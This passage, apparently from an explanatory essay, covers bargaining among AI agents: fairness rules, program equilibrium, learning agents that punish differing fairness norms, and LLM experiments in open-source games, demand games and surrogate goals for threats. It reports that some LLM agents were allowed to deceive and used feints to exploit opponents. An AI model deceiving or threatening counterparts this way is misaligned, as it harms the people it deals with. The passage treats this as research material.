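The mathematics is correct, and it also shows why the function is easy to agree on. The function determines very little, because the principals bargain over the division through the sets they choose. A rule that fixed both demands and left the principals no sets to adjust would determine the whole division, so they would have reason to fight over it. Van Damme's procedure constrains the division for the same reason, since its list of admissible rules prevents a principal from offsetting the outcome with a rule designed for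 that purpose.

The argument also relies on what the principals expect. The proof changes both sides' sets at once, but each principal controls only its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the principals expect the same range of results under every function, which they call reasonable but don't prove. If A believes that B will accept any improvement no matter which function they use, A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky by 5.6, and the choice of function is a bargaining problem again. Even principals who don't care which function they use can fail to match if they must choose simultaneously. With two equally good functions and no convention, they would pick different ones half the time.

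### Changing what the rules start from

The three rules do agree when payoffs are money that the sides can pass to each other. In the example, the deal that gives A everything has the largest total, 100. If A can pay B any part of that, the feasible set becomes a triangle in which every efficient deal adds up to 100, and all three rules pick 50 each.

An early program called Freaky Fairness uses this kind of division. For two players, it amounts to:

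```
if other_program == this_program:
    play the actions with the largest total payoff
    pay each side what it could secure alone,
        plus half of what remains
else:
    hold the other side down to its floor
```

The division is the two-player form of the Shapley value, a standard way to share a joint gain according to what each participant adds. When the pie is 100 and failure pays A 30 and B 10, A gets 60 and B gets 40, as in Nash's 1953 procedure. The program's inventor first presented it as an equilibrium for any number of players, but acknowledged in 2011 that a reader had found a mistake, which made it much less widely applicable. For two players, the usual copy-checking argument supports it as long as the programs control the payments. The same argument supports a program with any other division above the floors, so the principals still need a reason to choose this one.

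The sides can also dispute what each "could secure alone". The inventor considered a game worth 6 in total. Measuring each side's strength by what it can guarantee when it moves first gave one player slightly less than 3, and measuring it by what that player can get when it moves second gave slightly more. The two measures are equal once the players can randomise, but a side can still gain from being able to make threats. Suppose that in the plain pie A could also inflict a loss of 20 on B without losing anything itself. B's floor drops to −20, and the amount to be shared above the floors rises to 120. The program now gives A 60 and B 40, so A gets 10 more than it would without the threat, even though it never carries the threat out.

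In 2022, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed a rule that starts from the Pareto meet minimum, the least each side receives in any efficient outcome, instead of from what happens when talks fail. A's power to hurt B doesn't affect this starting point, because no efficient deal includes the harm. In the plain pie, the starting point stays at (0, 0) and an even split remains the natural result.

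Applied to the three-rule problem, this starting point has a surprising effect. The efficient deals run from (20, 40) to (100, 0), so the Pareto meet minimum is (20, 0). The outcomes that improve on it form a triangle, and Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both pick the middle of its efficient edge, which is (60, 20). The clash between those two rules is gone. (The egalitarian rule still differs, at about 46.7 and 26.7.)

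A rule that ignores what happens without a deal can also give a side less than it could get without one. If A could get 60 from a pie of 100 without a deal, an even split would leave A with 50, which is below its floor, and no program equilibrium could sustain it. Diffractor also doesn't explain how two sides would come to adopt the proposal. In the three-rule problem, B gets 25 under Nash and 22.2 under Kalai–Smorodinsky if the rule starts from zero, but only 20 under either if it starts from the Pareto meet minimum, so B has a reason to refuse the new starting point.

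## What have experiments with learning agents and language models shown?

Economists can show in theory that different fairness rules lead to incompatible demands, and experiments with trained agents have produced the same conflict. Experiments with programs that read each other's source code are newer, and most use the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is clear which outcome is good.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

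In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn separately and meet only after training, as they would if two companies each trained a negotiator. These agents respond to what the other side does over many rounds instead of reading its code.

In the simplest game, each player chooses B or S, and both get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose B, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Three reasonable rules lead to different outcomes here. Both choosing B gives the largest total, both choosing S gives the most equal split, and a fair coin toss between those two outcomes gives the largest Nash product.

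In a second game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Both agents must step on some coins together to collect them, while only the agent of the matching color can collect the others. Always collecting the joint coins gives the largest total, but one agent gains more from them. A rule that penalizes inequality therefore lets the other agent sometimes take a coin of its own color.

Many of the agents used a form of tit for tat. Each learned to cooperate according to one rule and punished an opponent that seemed to break it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a symmetric coin game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same rule and much worse if they followed different ones. The table gives scores for the asymmetric coin game, where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under one of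 the two rules.

| | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rules score 0.12 when assigned to the two agents one way and 0.92 when swapped. This is probably because in the first case each agent follows the rule that favors itself, so one takes coins that the other treats as stolen. In the second case each follows the rule that favors its opponent, so neither has anything to punish. Consistent with this, Stastny and colleagues found agents punishing opponents that were only following a different fair rule.

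Agents that accept either rule start with one and switch when the opponent appears to follow the other. This flexibility raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent had it. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. But a flexible agent ends up following the rule of any rigid opponent, so its principal gets a worse outcome than under its own favorite rule when the two rules differ. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which flexible agents fail less often but are easier to exploit. Principals who expect bargaining to fail still have a reason to let their agents accept other rules besides their favorite.

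### Language models that write programs

Early programs made little use of each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

Language models read code much better. In a test described in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. Newer models have long surpassed those tested, so the scores probably understate what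 models can do now.

The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a Python program that played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin game in which a player hurts the other by taking its coins. The agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing, and each program could read its current opponent while running. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were told to do so without deception, and a third group was allowed to deceive where it helped.

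In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. In the coin game, they became more elaborate. One program listed its possible moves, predicted a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best result. The agents allowed to deceive tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

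The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

These results are weaker evidence about transparency than the set-up suggests. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward, relying instead on the history of play. Tit for tat uses only that history, so repetition could have sustained much of the cooperation without any code-reading. The agents also had no need to bargain over how to divide the gains, because both games are symmetric and have one obvious way to cooperate.

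### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass's own experiment comes closer to dividing a pie. Each strategy is a short document in plain English. One player, the dictator, controls a pot of 60 and can either split it evenly or take it all, depending on what the other player's document says. The players then swap roles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies.

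Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every other and with itself. The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last, because only the unconditional sharer shared with it. Payoffs in this game rise more slowly than money, so a player that rewards cooperation by giving away half the pot loses only about a fifth of the payoff that the recipient gains.

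When Mirror plays against itself, its rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Proof-based programs need Löb's theorem to resolve this kind of circularity. Here the language model simply judged that Mirror should share.

Two other strategies took from each other, although both were designed to protect cooperation and each could read the other's reasons in full. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with players that are generous to exploiters, because their generosity keeps exploitation profitable. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Chivalry therefore punishes Cooperation coalition for taking from generous players, and Cooperation coalition punishes Chivalry for being too kind to them.

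The experiment still leaves out the central difficulty of bargaining, because only the dictator decides and so two demands can never conflict. Nobody can hold out for 60% either, since the only choices are half and everything.

### Programs that are only partly visible

A large neural network is much harder to read than a page of Python or English. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when each side's behavior depends more loosely on the other's.

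Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace each program with an adjustable number, θ. In their basic model,

probability that A cooperates = σ(θ_A + γθ_B),

and the same formula with the letters exchanged applies to B. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The coupling γ measures how strongly each side's behavior depends on the other's number. Each side then changes its own number in small steps, always in the direction that raises its own payoff.

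The grab game with a 50–50 deal shows how coupling can make selfish learners cooperate. Suppose both sides start by keeping to the deal half the time. Keeping to it earns a side 25 on average and grabbing earns 50, so a side loses 25 by cooperating. But the other side's cooperation raises its average payoff from 10 to 65, a gain of 55. When A raises its number, B's cooperation rises by γ times as much as A's. A therefore gains if 55γ is greater than 25, so γ must be above about 0.45. Below that, both sides drift toward grabbing.

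Todorov and colleagues derive this threshold for symmetric games with two actions, and in simulations of four such games the change occurred close to the predicted value. In a version with neural networks, the agents also had to learn how strongly to depend on each other. They reached good outcomes if they started above the threshold, but not reliably if they started with no dependence.

Todorov and colleagues leave asymmetric dependence to future work and have no result on how two sides would settle an unequal division. Applying their formula to a small demand game suggests that coupling can even do harm. Suppose each side can demand only 60 or 40. Without coupling, a slight difference between the two learners grows until one nearly always demands 60 and the other 40, and they use the whole pie. With γ at 1, both sides always have the same probability of demanding 40, so they can't settle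 into different roles. The best they can do is to demand 40 five times out of six, which gives each an average of 41.7 and wastes a sixth of the pie. (If they could also demand 50, acting alike would be no handicap.)

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency differently. Each program receives the probability that it is facing each possible opponent, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with, and a more cautious program requires a higher probability. They measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removes.

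One study tested eight programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found a sharp transparency threshold for cooperation. When the information was based on how the programs behave and programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50%, the threshold was 14%, or 7% if the information reflected similarity in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

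These thresholds depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate with each other.

A theorem in the same paper by Duclaux and colleagues matters more for bargaining. If each side can make its program take any action without changing the information the other program receives about it, and nobody randomises, programs can sustain only the equilibria of the base game. In the grab game, this rules out every efficient deal and leaves only mutual grabbing. In the plain pie, it rules out only wasteful divisions other than the one in which both sides demand everything, so all 101 efficient splits can still be sustained.

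### Language models in the demand game

No published experiment seems to have had language models play the Nash demand game through programs that read each other's code. Models have played the game without seeing each other's code, and work on binding agreements in ordinary language has begun, for example in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026).

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in the demand game, where their average demands when they played each other were mostly between 32% and 51% of the pie. A model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't predict how much it demanded.

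Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% on average. Two bargainers with demands in that range would always agree, but would leave 18% to 36% of the pie unclaimed. The averages don't show how often demands clashed. The game also treats both sides alike, which makes an even split the natural guess, so Affonso's results don't show what the models would do if one side had a reasonable argument for 60%.

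It isn't surprising that success in one game fails to predict behavior in the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know what cooperation is, and the difficulty is stopping either from cheating. Tit for tat solves this by copying the opponent. In the demand game, copying works only if the demand is 50. If B copies A's demand of 60, both get nothing, and if B copies a demand of 40, they leave 20 unclaimed. B has to answer 60 with 40, but if B always gives way, A has a reason to demand 70.

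Enforcement is hardly a problem in the plain pie, because neither side gains by deviating from an efficient split. So a model could cooperate perfectly in every Prisoner's Dilemma without ever having to decide who gets the larger share. In a more informative experiment, separately developed models would submit programs, without prior contact, to divide a pie for which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give different splits. The rate of clashes would show how much reading each other's code helps the programs settle who gets the larger share.

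### Redirecting threats

Researchers have also tested whether language models can adopt surrogate goals, one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. If the business owner's AI agent cares as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out that threat would cost the rival the same amount but wouldn't harm the owner.

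The agent must respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to the harmless threat, the rival would have a reason to go back to the harmful one. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and compared the responses under four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
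- A three-step procedure detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and has the model respond to the rewritten version in a fresh context.
- A variant of this procedure uses a model with extra training in the rewriting step.

The fresh context matters because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat when its context shows that the threat is harmless. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure matched the two responses about equally well, and both did much better than prompting. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it changes the model's behavior only when it detects a surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects in some tests. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is a very old model.

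The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues shows that an agent can follow such a policy fairly closely. It doesn't show that a rival would believe this and switch threats, because the scenarios are fixed texts with no opponent who chooses what to threaten. The scenarios also don't have two programs making competing demands, so the experiment doesn't show how often surrogate goals would reduce the harm from a real clash.

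Evidence on how models reason about commitments is even thinner. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out a later safe Pareto improvement, and whether they can recognise such an improvement from its definition. He reports that the models available at the time were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. He calls this anecdotal and gives no figures, and newer models may do better.
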